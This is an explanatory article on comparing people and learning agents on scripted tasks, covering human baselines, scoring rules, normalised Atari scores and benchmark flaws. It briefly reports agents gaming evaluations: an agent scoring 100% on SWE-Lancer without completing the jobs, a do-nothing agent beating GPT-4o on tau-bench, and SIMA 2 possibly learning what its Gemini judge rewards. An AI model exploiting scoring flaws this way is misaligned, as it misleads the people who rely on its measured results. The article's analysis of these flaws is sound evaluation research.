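# Comparing people and learning agents on the same scripted tasks

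## Scripted tasks, learning agents and why a score needs a human reference

A human baseline is the measured performance of a specified group of people on the same tasks given to an artificial agent. Researchers collect these baselines in video games, simulated homes, web browsing and office software. In each setting, the task begins with a fixed instruction, and a program checks whether the attempt succeeded. Many claims that a system has reached, or nearly reached, human level are based on comparing its score with a human baseline.

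### Learning agents

In this field, an agent is a system that receives observations from an environment, such as the image on a screen, and responds with actions, such as key presses and mouse movements. Its policy is the function that turns observations into actions. A learning agent's policy comes from training on data, demonstrations or reward instead of being written by a programmer.

In imitation learning, people do the tasks while software records what appeared on their screens and which actions they took. Training then adjusts the agent's policy until it gives those actions a high probability. DeepMind's Interactive Agents Group worked largely in this way in *Imitating Interactive Intelligence* (2020). The group recorded 610,608 short sessions in which one person typed an instruction and another carried it out in a simulated playroom, and it used nine tenths of them for training. The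 basic method, behavioural cloning, minimises the average over the recordings of

−Σₜ ln π(aₜ | o≤ₜ)

where π is the policy, aₜ is the action that the person took at time t, and o≤ₜ is everything that the person had observed up to then. Nothing in the formula registers whether the person succeeded. Kevin Murphy's *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) accordingly describes imitation as learning from an expert's behaviour when the agent observes no rewards.

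In reinforcement learning, an agent acts and receives a numerical signal called reward. Training makes successful behaviour more likely by shifting the agent's policy towards whatever brought more reward. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of the field, gives the quantity to maximise as the expected value of Σₜ γᵗrₜ, the discounted sum of the rewards rₜ over an attempt. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, can make later rewards count for less.

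The survey *Interactive Imitation Learning for Dexterous Robotic Manipulation* (2025) treats the quality of the demonstrations as an upper bound on the policy an agent learns by imitating them. Learning from reward removes that bound, but the agent must succeed by chance before it has a success to learn from. The Interactive Agents Group pointed out that if an untrained agent succeeds once in a thousand attempts, a human judge has to watch about 1,000 attempts before there is one to reward. Developers can combine the two methods. *SIMA 2* (2025), by Google DeepMind's SIMA Team, describes an agent that plays 3D video games from the screen image with keyboard and mouse commands. The team trained it mostly on recordings of human play and then added reinforcement learning.

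### Scripted tasks and scoring rules

A scripted task, also called a probe task, has a fixed or templated instruction, and a program scores the result. One template in *Imitating Interactive Intelligence* is "Put an X near a Y", so an agent might be told to put a ball near a bed. An episode is a single attempt, from the starting state to success, failure or a time limit. For this task, the software lays out a random room, checks that no ball is already within a metre of a bed, and shows the instruction after a delay of up to ten seconds. The episode ends with a score of one as soon as a ball is within a metre of a bed, or with a score of zero if that hasn't happened after two minutes. This programmed condition is the scoring rule, and the success rate is the share of episodes that score one.

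The same kind of program can be used for both training and measurement. The SIMA Team defined each of its reinforcement learning tasks as a starting game state, a text instruction and a verification function, and rewarded the agent when it succeeded. The Interactive Agents Group used its scoring rules only for measurement.

Scoring is easiest when the scoring program can read objects' positions directly. Commercial games seldom allow this, so the SIMA Team wrote programs that read the text on the screen, check pixel colours and inspect the agent's key presses. For some tasks, the message that signals success must stay on the screen for several seconds, which makes it harder for an agent to pass by accident.

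The alternative is to let people interact freely with the agent and judge it. A person enters the virtual house, makes up instructions on the spot and decides whether the agent has carried them out. This comes closest to measuring what the designers of such agents want to know, but it takes many hours of human time. DeepMind's Interactive Agents Team reported in *Evaluating Multimodal Interactive Agents* (2022) that it judged each agent over about 2,200 five-minute episodes, or some 180 hours of human play, with an average of 3.5 instructions per episode. The scores varied between judges, and between sessions with the same judge. People also tended to give easier instructions to weaker agents, so two agents' scores were not based on the same tasks.

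Scripted scoring takes almost no effort to run, but the rules are laborious to write and hard to get right. A rule for lifting, for example, must specify how high an object has to rise, and the right height may be different for a table. *Creating Multimodal Interactive Agents with Imitation and Self-Supervised Learning* (2021), an earlier paper by the same team, describes colour questions on which agents scored low partly because nobody had foreseen all the valid answers, such as "light blue", "sky blue" or "cyan". When the team later corrected its rule for counting questions, the score changed by up to 30%. Scripted tasks also cover a narrow range of behaviour. An agent that cannot speak at all could still do very well on a test of moving objects.

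In 2022 the team proposed a compromise in which software replays a recorded human session up to a chosen moment, the agent takes over, and people later watch the video and mark success or failure. This took less than a sixth of the human hours that live judging required. On a set of reference episodes, the raters' balanced accuracy (the average of their accuracy on successes and on failures) was close to 90%. The SIMA Team, which also uses raters for tasks that no program can score, collects five independent ratings for each video because raters disagree.

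### What a success rate of 37% leaves open

The best agent in *Imitating Interactive Intelligence* succeeded in 37% of its attempts to put one object near another. The group typically ran 1,000 episodes per task, so the standard error is about 1.5 percentage points. The figure is precise, but a reader can't tell from it whether the agent is good at the task.

The task may be trivial. Zhu, Jin and colleagues examined ten tests for AI agents in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025). One of the tests, τ-bench, puts the agent in the role of a customer-service worker. Some of its airline tasks are deliberately impossible, such as a request to change a non-refundable ticket, and for these the scoring rule counts an unchanged database as success. An agent that does nothing therefore scores 38%, more than the 35% scored by an agent built on OpenAI's model GPT-4o.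 A score of 37% would be worse than doing nothing on the airline tasks but a real achievement on the test's retail tasks, where a do-nothing agent scores only 6%.

Some tasks may also be impossible. OSWorld is a collection of tasks in ordinary desktop software, and Zhu and colleagues found that 13 of its 46 Chrome browser tasks had broken because websites had changed since its release. Suppose an agent passes 17 of the 46, or 37%. If nobody could have passed the broken 13, the agent passed 17 of the remaining 33, or 52%. Another OSWorld task asked for the battery percentage of a virtual machine that had no battery information.

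An ambiguous instruction lowers scores in a different way, because the performer can do something sensible and still fail. Zhu and colleagues give an example from BIRD, a test of writing database queries, in which the task is to find details of "the country with the smallest population". A reasonable query could return every country tied for last place or just one country, but the scoring program compares the output with a single reference answer. The instruction to put a ball near a bed is also ambiguous, because it does not mention the one-metre limit.

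Finally, the program may score the attempt wrongly. In *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026), Dong, Ma and colleagues reviewed the full record of actions and screenshots for 150 attempts that five tests had recorded as failures. They judged 15.3% of the verdicts wrong, with a 95% confidence interval from 10.4% to 22.0%. In 10.7% of the cases the program had rejected valid work, and in 4.7% the task was broken. If valid work made up 10.7% of the failures behind a score of 37%, the true success rate would be about 44%. But the same correction can't safely be applied to every test, because the rate of rejected valid work ranged from none of 24 attempts on one test to 5 of 23 on another. The audit looked only at failures, so it could not detect undeserved successes. Zhu and colleagues report an undeserved success on WebArena, a test of web browsing, where the language model serving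 as judge passed an answer whose figures added up to 53 minutes, although the correct travel time was 63.

### The floor baseline and the human baseline

Researchers interpret a score by comparing it with a low reference point and a high one. The low one, the floor baseline, is the score of a random, blind or otherwise handicapped agent. It shows how well a performer can do without the skill the task is meant to test. The counting task in *Imitating Interactive Intelligence* shows why this is necessary. The agent had to say how many objects of some type were in the room, and the answer was usually zero, one or two. The agent that did best on most of the tests scored 28%, but so did an agent trained without visual input, so the first agent's score is not evidence that it could count.

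The choice of handicap also affects how much of a score looks like skill. On the task of putting one object near another, the agent without vision scored 2%, while an agent that could see but never received the instruction scored 12%, presumably because anything that carries objects around a room will sometimes bring the right two together. Nearly all of the 37% looks like skill when compared with the blind agent's score, but about a third of it might be luck when compared with the score of the agent without instructions.

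The human baseline is the high reference point. People scored 65% on the same task in the Playroom environment, so the agent's 37% is better read as 28 points below the human score than as 63 points below a perfect one. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) propose in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* that people take the tasks under the same conditions as the system, with the same instructions, response format and tools. Not all tests include such reference points. Of the ten that Zhu and colleagues examined, six included results for people or another non-AI performer, and only one included results for a trivial agent.

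A human baseline has four uses, and they do not all require the same evidence.

A human reference can show that a task is possible. One clear success by one person is enough, and it rules out a broken task or an unreachable scoring rule. The SIMA Team used people as this kind of filter when it removed training tasks that a human could not complete within the time limit. This evidence may no longer hold if the task changes. Human experts had checked that the OSWorld tasks were solvable, but the websites changed afterwards. Failure by a handful of people does not show that a task is impossible.

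Human scores can also help estimate the highest score that anyone should expect. Vague instructions, faulty scoring and short time limits keep everyone's results below 100%, and the scores of people who take the tasks seriously show roughly how far below. In *SIMA 2*, some tasks lasted only three seconds, and players often ran out of time. The paper therefore reports human scores with and without the time limits and uses the score without limits as an approximate upper bound. An agent trained on reward can exceed the human score, in which case it may have found a better method or a flaw in the scoring rule.

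A third use is to put different tasks on one scale. The agent that scored 37% at placing objects scored 79% at lifting them. It may be bad at placing, or placing may be harder for everybody, and the two percentages alone don't show which. Researchers therefore often report a normalised score, which sets the floor at 0% and the human baseline at 100% for each task, before they average or compare tasks.

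The human baseline also helps outsiders understand the result. Few readers know how good a 70% success rate in a virtual house is, but most can follow a comparison with people. Such comparisons are easy to misreport. The results section of *Creating Multimodal Interactive Agents with Imitation and Self-Supervised Learning* reports that the agent succeeded in over 70% of live interactions, which was 75% of the human rate, but the abstract gives 75% as the agent's own success rate. Burnell and colleagues prefer to report the percentage of people whom a system outperforms, which at least requires researchers to measure more than an average. That percentage still depends on who took part. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026) points out that a claim of "human-level" performance holds only for a particular test and a particular sample of people.

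Without a human score for comparison, nobody can tell how much of an agent's failure is due to the agent and how much to the task. But a human score also depends on what the researchers told and showed the participants, how much they paid them and how much they let them practise.

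## What human failures reveal about the task

People rarely score 100% on scripted tasks, even when the instruction is only to pick up a toy. Some failures are their own mistakes, but others are caused by the task, and only those lower the attainable ceiling, which is the highest success rate a competent performer can expect on the task as written. When sensible people often fail an easy task, the scoring program may be checking something other than what the instruction asks for.

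### Six easy tasks in the Playroom

The Playroom in *Imitating Interactive Intelligence* is a simulated space that software fills at random with toys, containers and furniture. A person or an agent controls a robot that can walk, look around, pick up objects and type messages. The rooms are L-shaped, so the robot can't see everything from one spot. The Interactive Agents Group wrote six scripted tasks for this space, three that require an action and three that require an answer to a question. In each task, the instruction appears after a delay of up to ten seconds.

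| Task | Instruction | Condition for success | Time limit | People | Best agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go | Go near the X | The performer is within 1 m of X | 30 seconds | 84% | 69% |
| Lift | Lift an X | An X rises above 1 m | 2 minutes | 93% | 79% |
| Position | Put an X near a Y | An X is within 1 m of a Y | 2 minutes | 65% | 37% |
| Colour | What colour is the X? | The answer is on a list of accepted colours | 2 minutes | 73% | 57% |
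| Existence | Is there an X in the room? | The yes or no is correct | 2 minutes | 80% | 72% |
| Count | How many X are there in the room? | The number, from 0 to 5, is correct | 2 minutes | 85% | 28% |

Some of these rules are much stricter than others. In the lifting task, picking up a wrong object ends the episode with a score of zero. The positioning task has no such penalty, and the performer succeeds if the two objects come within a metre of each other, even briefly. The questions allow only one try because the episode ends as soon as the performer types anything.

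The group reports standard errors below 3 percentage points for all scores. For the human score of 65%, an error that small requires at least 250 independent attempts, so chance does not explain the differences in the table. Like the agent, the people played without outcome feedback.

The agent scored lowest on counting (28%) and positioning (37%), but human results on the same tasks suggest that these failures have different causes. People counted correctly 85% of the time, so the question is answerable, the scoring rule mostly works, and nearly all of the agent's trouble with counting is its own. People failed 35% of the positioning episodes, so much of what the agent lost there may be due to the task.

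### Why people failed

The group remarked that people did well but not perfectly, although the tasks need little planning or dexterity. It attributed this to success being subjective even in these tasks, so that what people counted as finished did not always match the programmed definition. If so, someone told to put a ball near a bed might drop it 1.3 metres away, think the job was done and score zero.

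For the mismatch to explain the score of 65%, the program would have to reject about 30% of good placements. This assumes that people placed objects as reliably as they lifted them, 93% of the time, and that the program never passed a bad placement (0.93 × 0.70 ≈ 0.65). A 30% rejection rate is high, but the instruction gives the distance only as "near", and distances are hard to judge on a screen. If the program measures from the centre of a large bed, it could even reject a ball lying against the edge.

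Carelessness would also lower the scores, but it can't explain the pattern. Slips matter most in the lifting task, where one wrong grab ends the attempt, and people failed it only 7% of the time. If lapses were equally common in all six tasks, they would account for at most 7 of the 35 points people lost on positioning. Lapses may have been more common on the existence question. A person who doesn't bother to look around the corner can guess and be right about half the time, because the software makes "yes" and "no" about equally common. People would score 80% if they knew the answer in 60% of the episodes and guessed in the rest.

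The controls were not too clumsy in general either, since lifting an object means finding it, walking to it, grabbing it and raising it. Lack of time better explains some failures. In the sessions the group recorded for training, people took 28 seconds on average to carry out an instruction, with a standard deviation of 18 seconds. Many of those instructions required more than a walk across the room, but the 30-second limit on the "go" task is still tight, especially if it includes the initial delay of up to ten seconds. Some of the 16% who failed may have run out of time.

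Errors in the scoring program are most likely in the colour task. For a different measurement, the team used software to check whether the coloured objects people mentioned were really in the room. Only 87% of the mentions passed, which the team blamed on colour words missing from its dictionary. The colour task also depends on a list of accepted answers, and an incomplete list caused problems with the team's 2021 colour questions. A room with two balls of different colours is another problem, because a person who types "which one?" uses up their only try.

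*Imitating Interactive Intelligence* also contains a hint that people were better at answering questions than the scripted scores suggest. The group trained a model to predict human judgements of recorded sessions, and it scored agents too highly on answering questions. The group thought this was probably because the human sessions used for training contained few failures. So people seldom judged other people's answers to be wrong, whereas the scripted rules marked between 15% and 27% of human answers as failures. The comparison is loose, because the recorded questions were improvised and may have been easier.

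Researchers could distinguish these explanations with better records. For positioning, the most useful thing to record is the distance between the two objects when the person stopped. If most failures lie between one and two metres, the threshold is the cause. If the person was still carrying the object when time ran out, the controls or the time limit are more likely causes. An untouched object suggests inattention or a misunderstanding. Researchers could also give a second group the instruction "put the ball within one metre of the bed". A success rate of around 90%, up from 65%, would show that the wording had caused most of the failures. For the questions, researchers only have to read the answers that the program marked wrong.

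The distribution of failures also helps identify their cause. Careless failures should cluster in a few people or late in long sessions, while failures due to wording or scoring should recur with particular objects and words, whoever is playing.

The cause matters because it determines whether 65% is a ceiling. An agent need not share people's boredom or their trouble with a mouse, so it could recover points that people lost in those ways. It can't easily recover points lost to an unstated threshold if it learned by imitating people, as the Playroom agent did. If people tend to stop 1.3 metres from the bed, that agent will have learned to stop there too. An agent trained on the score itself could learn the threshold and do better than 65%.

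### Human players in commercial games

DeepMind repeated the comparison in commercial video games, where human judges scored many of the tasks instead of a program. *Scaling Instructable Agents Across Many Simulated Worlds* (Abi Raad, Ahuja and colleagues, 2024) describes SIMA, the predecessor of SIMA 2, and compares it with people on tasks in the space exploration game *No Man's Sky*. The tasks ranged from "walk forward" to "use the analysis visor to identify new animals". The players already knew the game because they had helped record the training data.

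The players succeeded in 60% of the tasks and the agent in 34%. A version of the agent that never received the instructions succeeded in 11%, so plausible behaviour alone was rarely enough to succeed.

For these evaluations, the researchers used judges who had played the game for at least 16 hours. They asked the judges to fail any performer that did something irrelevant first, even if it then completed the task. The judges were not told that some videos showed people, since a judge who knew that a person was playing might have excused a small detour.

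Such detours account for some of the human failures. One player who was told to recharge the mining beam opened the starship menu first. Another who was told to mine oxygen switched to analysis mode after scanning. Most people would say that a player who looks through a menu and then recharges the beam has done what was asked. The rule is strict because an agent that tries everything will eventually do the right thing by accident. But it also counts normal human behaviour as failure, and the 60% includes those failures. Abi Raad and colleagues add that 100% may be impossible for anyone to reach, because the judges disagree about the more ambiguous tasks.

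SIMA 2, the next version of the agent, came much closer to the human score. It completed 65% of its tasks, compared with 71% for people and 31% for the first SIMA, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google DeepMind's SIMA 2 agent learns to think and act* (2025). These figures cover all the games used in training, and DeepMind's announcement of *SIMA 2* describes the tests as much harder than the earlier ones. Because the tests changed, the first SIMA's drop from 34% to 31% and the rise in the human score from 60% to 71% do not show that the agent got worse or that the players improved.

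*SIMA 2* plots human scores both with and without the agent's time limits, and SiliconANGLE does not specify which of these the 71% is. If it is the score with limits, the agent is six points behind people under the same time pressure, and further behind what they could do with more time. Human scores in combat tasks rose substantially without the limits.

The SIMA Team observed that its players struggled because they were often inattentive at the start of a task, the connection to the game was slow, and they could not operate the controls as fluidly as the agent. Inattention and trouble with the controls therefore caused failures here, though they explain few failures in the Playroom. These handicaps affect an agent less, which is another reason not to treat the players' score under time limits as the highest score possible.

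Other rules in these tests could cause people to fail. Some tasks allow only a few more actions after the task is finished, to test whether the agent recognises that it is done. A player who keeps moving out of habit would fail. The team also gave players all the steps of a multi-step task at once, whereas the agent received each step only after completing the one before. Players could plan ahead, but they had to remember the order.

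For two games that SIMA 2 had never trained on, the team recruited people who had general gaming experience but had not played either game. Newcomers learn the mechanics within two or three tasks, so the team counted only their first attempts. They succeeded in roughly 19% of 16 tasks in MineDojo, a research version of Minecraft, and 32% of 25 tasks in the Viking survival game ASKA. With one attempt per task, that would be three successes in MineDojo and eight in ASKA, and each success rate would have a standard error of more than nine percentage points. The team suggests that the agent's first attempts are approaching those of a human newcomer. Players who know the games do far better, so these scores are not the upper limit of human performance.

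An agent can outscore even experienced players. In a further experiment, people with several hours of practice in ASKA attempted a fixed set of tasks, and a Gemini model scored the recordings from 0 to 100, with 50 counting as success. SIMA 2 then practised the same tasks, using the Gemini model's scores as feedback, until its average score exceeded the players' average. It learned new skills, such as putting out a campfire. But because the same model provided both the training feedback and the final scores, part of the gain may have come from learning what that model scores highly, which the players had no chance to do.

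The SIMA Team warns against reading too much into any direct comparison, because people and agents failed in different ways. People were more likely to run out of time, while agents explored badly. A six-point gap in the average can therefore hide large differences in both directions on individual tasks.

### Which scoring faults a human run would catch

Having people attempt a new test can expose its faults before anyone blames an agent for them. Zhu and colleagues assessed ten tests for two kinds of validity. Task validity means that a performer can solve each task if and only if it has the skill being tested. Outcome validity means that a positive score shows that the performer completed the task. Seven of the tests had flaws in task validity, and seven had flaws in outcome validity.

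Impossible tasks are the easiest to catch. Anyone who had tried the 13 OSWorld browser tasks after the websites changed would have noticed that they no longer worked. Zhu and colleagues advise test designers to look for tasks that seem easy but that agents always fail. Human failures are a stronger warning, since an agent may just be bad at the task. Zhu and colleagues also recommend writing a program that solves each task. This proves that a solution exists, but it only tests the designer's own solution, and people try other routes and phrase their answers differently.

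Testing people on the tasks reveals grading rules that reject valid work, which Dong and colleagues found in about a tenth of the failures they audited. In the database test BIRD, an analyst who listed every country tied for the smallest population might be marked wrong, and would object. Zhu and colleagues cite earlier work in which unstated assumptions about answer format lowered measured performance by 5.3%. People who know the answer but write it differently would lose points for the same reason.

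Undeserved successes are much harder to find this way, because honest people do the work. Zhu and colleagues found that an agent could score 100% on SWE-Lancer, a test of freelance programming jobs, without completing any of them. A human engineer would do the jobs and pass, which would not expose the flaw. In KernelBench, which tests programs for graphics chips, the checks used too narrow a range of inputs and overstated the share of correct programs by 31 percentage points. A human programmer's faulty code could pass the same checks, but researchers would notice only if they reviewed the passes as well as the failures. A do-nothing agent or another floor baseline is better for finding this kind of error.

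Some faults affect only machines. In WebArena, limits on how often a visitor could load pages prevented agents from completing tasks, but a person clicking at a normal pace might never reach them. A high human score is good evidence that the tasks are possible and that the rules accept ordinary solutions, but the test may still pass bad work.

### Keeping only the tasks that people solve

Designers often remove tasks that look suspicious after a human run. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) did this with a set of very short software tasks in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. One task asks which of four files is most likely to contain a password, and "credentials.txt" is among the choices. The researchers' organisation, METR, measures the capabilities of AI systems by how long skilled people take to do the same work. The researchers wrote 71 of the short tasks without seeing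 how any model performed on them. METR employees with relevant expertise attempted the tasks to provide a human baseline, and the researchers dropped those that more than one employee failed, leaving 66.

Removing a task when two professionals fail it is sensible, because a one-step question that two professionals get wrong is probably unclear. But this rule also guarantees a good human score. Each multiple-choice task had four human attempts and each fill-in task had three, so the tasks that remained had success rates of at least 75% and 67%, respectively. Participants could also keep trying on the fill-in tasks until they succeeded or gave up. They succeeded in 236 of 249 attempts, or 95%, which is well above those minimums, but the researchers had already removed the tasks with the worst human results.

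The effect is largest for tasks of middling difficulty. Take a task that people complete 65% of the time, as in the Playroom's positioning task, and give it four independent attempts. It survives if at most one attempt fails, which has a probability of

0.65⁴ + 4 × 0.35 × 0.65³ ≈ 0.56

Tasks of this kind that are kept will show an average human success rate of 83% in the attempts used to select them, but new people would still score 65% on them. The 18-point difference comes entirely from selection.

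ARC-AGI-3, a reasoning test from 2026 made up of small interactive environments, has a looser filter. Its designers kept environments that at least two of ten people fully solved. If each person independently solves an environment with probability p, it passes with probability

1 − (1 − p)¹⁰ − 10p(1 − p)⁹

This is 62% for an environment that one person in five can solve, and 85% for one that three in ten can solve. The claim that humans can solve 100% of the environments is therefore partly true by construction, because an environment that nobody solved could not be in the set. It means that some people could solve each environment, but not that a typical person could solve all or even most of them.

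METR's longer tasks show that people can often fail at tasks that are humanly possible. Kwa and colleagues confirmed that at least one person had completed every task in their collection, though sometimes that person was a staff member whose attempt did not count towards the baseline. Of the 558 baseline attempts at the longer tasks, only 286, or about half, succeeded.

Filtering tasks by human success also biases the comparison with agents in people's favor. It removes tasks that people find hard, including any that an agent would find easy. Kwa and colleagues point to a related problem in tests whose designers select questions that current models get wrong. A designer who applied both filters would produce a gap between people and machines regardless of their general abilities.

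Selection does less damage if researchers use one group of people to choose the tasks and another to set the baseline. They can also publish the results for the tasks they dropped, which are often the most useful results for checking the scoring rule. With four attempts under METR's rule, the Playroom's positioning task would have had a 44% chance of being dropped, and dropping it would have removed the best evidence that the program's definition of "near" differed from people's.

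## Turning human results into a scale

The Playroom agent scored 8 points below people on the existence question and 57 points below them on counting. Normalising the scores makes such gaps comparable, but the result depends on which floor score and which people researchers choose.

### The normalised score

To normalise a score, researchers use a straight line, f(x) = ax + b, that gives the floor baseline a value of 0 and the human baseline a value of 1. Setting f(floor) = 0 gives b = −a × floor, and setting f(human) = 1 then gives a = 1 / (human − floor). The result is

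normalised score = (agent − floor) / (human − floor)

which researchers often state as a percentage. Doubling every raw score, or adding 100 to each, leaves it unchanged, so the formula can put a game scored in tens of points next to one scored in millions.

The formula assumes that reaching the floor score takes none of the skill being measured, that the people followed the same rules as the agent, and that their performance is a sensible unit of measurement. Because the formula is linear, a rise from 60% to 65% counts as much as a rise from 75% to 80%, even if the second is much harder to achieve.

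The table applies the formula to the Playroom scores in *Imitating Interactive Intelligence*, with the agent that had no vision as the floor.

| Task | Floor | Best agent | People | Agent ÷ people | Normalised score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lift | 0% | 79% | 93% | 85% | 85% |
| Go | 17% | 69% | 84% | 82% | 78% |
| Colour | 14% | 57% | 73% | 78% | 73% |
| Existence | 56% | 72% | 80% | 90% | 67% |
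| Position | 2% | 37% | 65% | 57% | 56% |
| Count | 28% | 28% | 85% | 33% | 0% |

On the existence task, the blind agent scored 56% without seeing the room. People scored 24 points above that and the agent scored 16 points above it, so the agent's normalised score is 67%. Simply dividing the agent's score by the human score gives 90%, which makes existence look like the agent's best task, because it includes the points available without seeing the room. On counting, the agent did no better than the blind agent, so the 33% in the division column comes entirely from guessing.

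For questions, subtracting the floor also lets us estimate how often a performer knew the answer. Suppose a performer knows the answer in a share k of the episodes and guesses in the rest, with probability g of being right. The score is then s = k + (1 − k)g, which gives k = (s − g)/(1 − g). With g at 0.56, people knew the answer to the existence question in 55% of the episodes and the agent in 36%. Dividing the agent's share by the human share cancels the 1 − g and gives 67% again. This interpretation is valid only if people and agents guess equally well.

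A different floor can change the result substantially. The agent that never received the instruction scored 2% on counting, presumably because it seldom had any indication that there was a question to answer. With that agent as the floor, the best agent's normalised counting score rises from 0% to 31%. On positioning, the same change lowers the score from 56% to 47%. A cautious researcher would set the floor for each task at the highest score that any unskilled agent gets.

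Normalised scores are also less precise than raw scores, especially when people barely outperform the floor, because the formula divides by the gap between the human score and the floor. If all three existence scores had standard errors of 3 percentage points, the upper limit for the Playroom results, the normalised 67% would have a standard error of about 16 points, because the gap is only 24 points. For lifting, where the gap is 93 points, the standard error would be about 4 points.

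### Atari and the human tester

The formula is best known for its use in Atari games. The Arcade Learning Environment is software that lets agents play more than 60 Atari 2600 games. In 2015 Volodymyr Mnih and colleagues at DeepMind used it to compare DQN, an agent that learned from the screen image, with a professional games tester. The tester practised each game for about two hours and then played episodes of up to five minutes with the sound off.

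*Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (2026) lists mean scores for the tester and a random player, and still uses both as fixed references. Researchers disagree on how to describe the tester. That paper uses the word "professional", while Fan (2021), in *A Review for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Atari*, calls the baseline the human average. Toromanoff, Wirbel and Moutarde (2019), in *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?*, call it a beginner's baseline.

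Summarising dozens of games in one number causes another problem. *NASDAQ* (2026) reports mean normalised scores between 54% and 125% for five agents on Atari 100k, a version of the test with 26 games and a short training period. DreamerV3, an agent that learns partly inside its own model of the game, has the highest mean. Here are its results in the first eight games alphabetically, normalised with the 2015 references.

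| Game | Random player | Tester | DreamerV3 | Normalised score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alien | 227.8 | 7,127.7 | 1,118 | 13% |
| Amidar | 5.8 | 1,719.5 | 97 | 5% |
| Assault | 222.4 | 742.0 | 683 | 89% |
| Asterix | 210.0 | 8,503.3 | 1,062 | 10% |
| Bank Heist | 14.2 | 753.1 | 398 | 52% |
| Battle Zone | 2,360.0 | 37,187.5 | 20,300 | 52% |
| Boxing | 0.1 | 12.1 | 82 | 683% |
| Breakout | 1.7 | 30.5 | 10 | 29% |

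The mean of the eight normalised scores is 116%, although the agent beat the tester only in Boxing. The median is 40%. An agent that plays a game badly scores near 0%, but the games share no upper limit for good play. In Boxing the tester scored only 12 points more than a random player, so every 12 points the agent scores add 100 percentage points to its normalised score.

Many researchers now prefer the interquartile mean, which drops the lowest and highest quarters of the results and averages the rest. For these eight games it is 36%. *Sample-Efficient Ensemble Reinforcement Learning at Scale* (2026) uses it because Breakout, Boxing and Krull are relatively easy for agents and would otherwise inflate the mean. Fan points out that developers can raise the median by tuning an agent for the games near the middle, and that the median doesn't reflect how well the agent does in its best games.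 Fan recommends reporting both the mean and the median.

The choice of summary can change which agent ranks first. In Fan's comparison, Agent57 ranked first when each game's score was capped at 100%, because it had beaten the human baseline in all 57 games. MuZero was ahead of Agent57 on the uncapped mean and median.

### World records as the reference

Toromanoff and colleagues argued that claims of superhuman play were misleading, because the tester played far below the best human level. They replaced the tester's scores with world records from the website Twin Galaxies, which had records for 58 of the games. They then reassessed Rainbow, an agent that combines six improvements to DQN.

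With the tester as the reference, Rainbow had a median score of about 200% and a mean of about 800%. With the records as the reference, its median was 4.2% and its mean 24.1%, and it exceeded the record in two games. The records had a median of about 4,400% on the tester's scale. Dividing 200% by 4,400% gives 4.5%, close to the 4.2% that Toromanoff and colleagues found, although the ratio of two medians need not equal the median of the ratios.

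Rainbow-IQN, an improved version of Rainbow, averaged 28,015 points in Asterix. That is 337% of the tester's score after normalisation but only 2.8% of the record of a million points. The agent could therefore be called superhuman or hopeless based on the same games, depending on which human score is used for comparison.

Over the 54 games that have both a tester's score and a record, the records' mean on the tester's scale was about 99,300%, and Video Pinball accounts for about 85% of it. In that game a random player scored 15,721 points, the tester 17,668 and the record holder 89,218,328. The tester's lead over random play was so small that the record comes out at nearly 4.6 million percent. Without Video Pinball, the mean would be about 15,000%.

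World records are a poor measure of ordinary human ability, and they make agents look weaker than the tester's scores do. A record is a single best attempt by an exceptional player, whereas Toromanoff and colleagues averaged an agent's scores over 100 consecutive episodes. Some records are also estimates, because players had reported their playing time or the distance they drove instead of a score. In games where points keep accumulating, a record partly measures endurance, so an agent with 3% of the record may have nearly all the skill needed to play but lose its last life too soon.

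A mean on the record scale can still overstate an agent's performance. Fan reports that Agent57's mean was 126%, yet no agent in the comparison had broken more than 22 of the 57 records.

### How the time limit changes the score

In some games, such as Atlantis and Enduro, a trained agent never dies, and its score is roughly proportional to the time it may play. Researchers have used limits of both five and 30 minutes. The human tester had five minutes, so an agent given 30 could score about six times as much without playing any better.

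Toromanoff and colleagues measured the effect after retraining Rainbow under stricter rules. That retraining had already lowered its median from 4.2% to 2.6% of the record.

| Time limit | Median | Mean | Games above the world record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 2.35% | 14.86% | 0 |
| 30 minutes | 2.61% | 17.09% | 1 |
| None | 2.83% | 24.54% | 3 |

The agent is the same in each row. The median hardly changes, but the mean rises by two thirds, and a few games that the agent can play almost indefinitely account for much of that gain. The mean would have risen further if the researchers had not counted endless games as 200% of the record.

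Short time limits also hide differences between agents. In Atlantis and Video Pinball, several strong agents had almost identical scores because all of them were still playing when time ran out. Toromanoff and colleagues therefore recommended removing the limit and ending an episode only after five minutes without reward. They needed the five-minute rule because a bug sometimes left Battle Zone running forever with nothing happening. They also pointed out that people had taken several hours to set many of the records, so no agent could match them in half an hour.

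Fan prefers to keep the 30-minute limit because agents may otherwise circle forever in games such as Kangaroo, and because it rewards agents that score quickly. Both arguments are reasonable, but comparing agents with people requires the same limit for both. Stopping an agent after 30 minutes puts it at a disadvantage against the records but at an advantage against the tester.

### How researchers report Atari results now

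Despite the criticism, papers from 2026 still use the 2015 scale, with random play at 0 and a human reference at 1. The main change is in how they summarise results across games. *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options* (2026) gives the median, mean and interquartile mean with 95% confidence intervals, for episodes of up to 30 minutes. It also gives the optimality gap, which is the average shortfall below the human reference, with no credit for exceeding it. *Sample-Efficient Ensemble Reinforcement Learning at Scale* adds a curve showing what fraction of all runs passed each normalised score, so readers can see whether a high average comes from many games or a few.

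Researchers still use "superhuman" in different ways. *Reframing Object-Centric Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies it to any normalised score above 1. *Measure the Sim-to-Real Gap* (2026) uses the same formula with either the average or the best human score as the reference, but reserves "superhuman" for agents that exceed the best. The second convention is better because an agent that beats the average may still score below the best human.

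### Human time as a measure of difficulty

An agent's success rate on a fixed set of tasks can't exceed 100%, so it reveals little further progress once agents can do nearly all of them. Researchers can instead rate each task by the effort it takes people, then measure how demanding a task an agent can complete. ARC-AGI-3 measures human effort in actions, and METR measures it in time. In METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, an agent's 50% time horizon is the task length, in human working time, at which the agent is expected to succeed half the time.

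Kwa and colleagues estimate the horizon with the formula

p = σ((log h − log t) · β)

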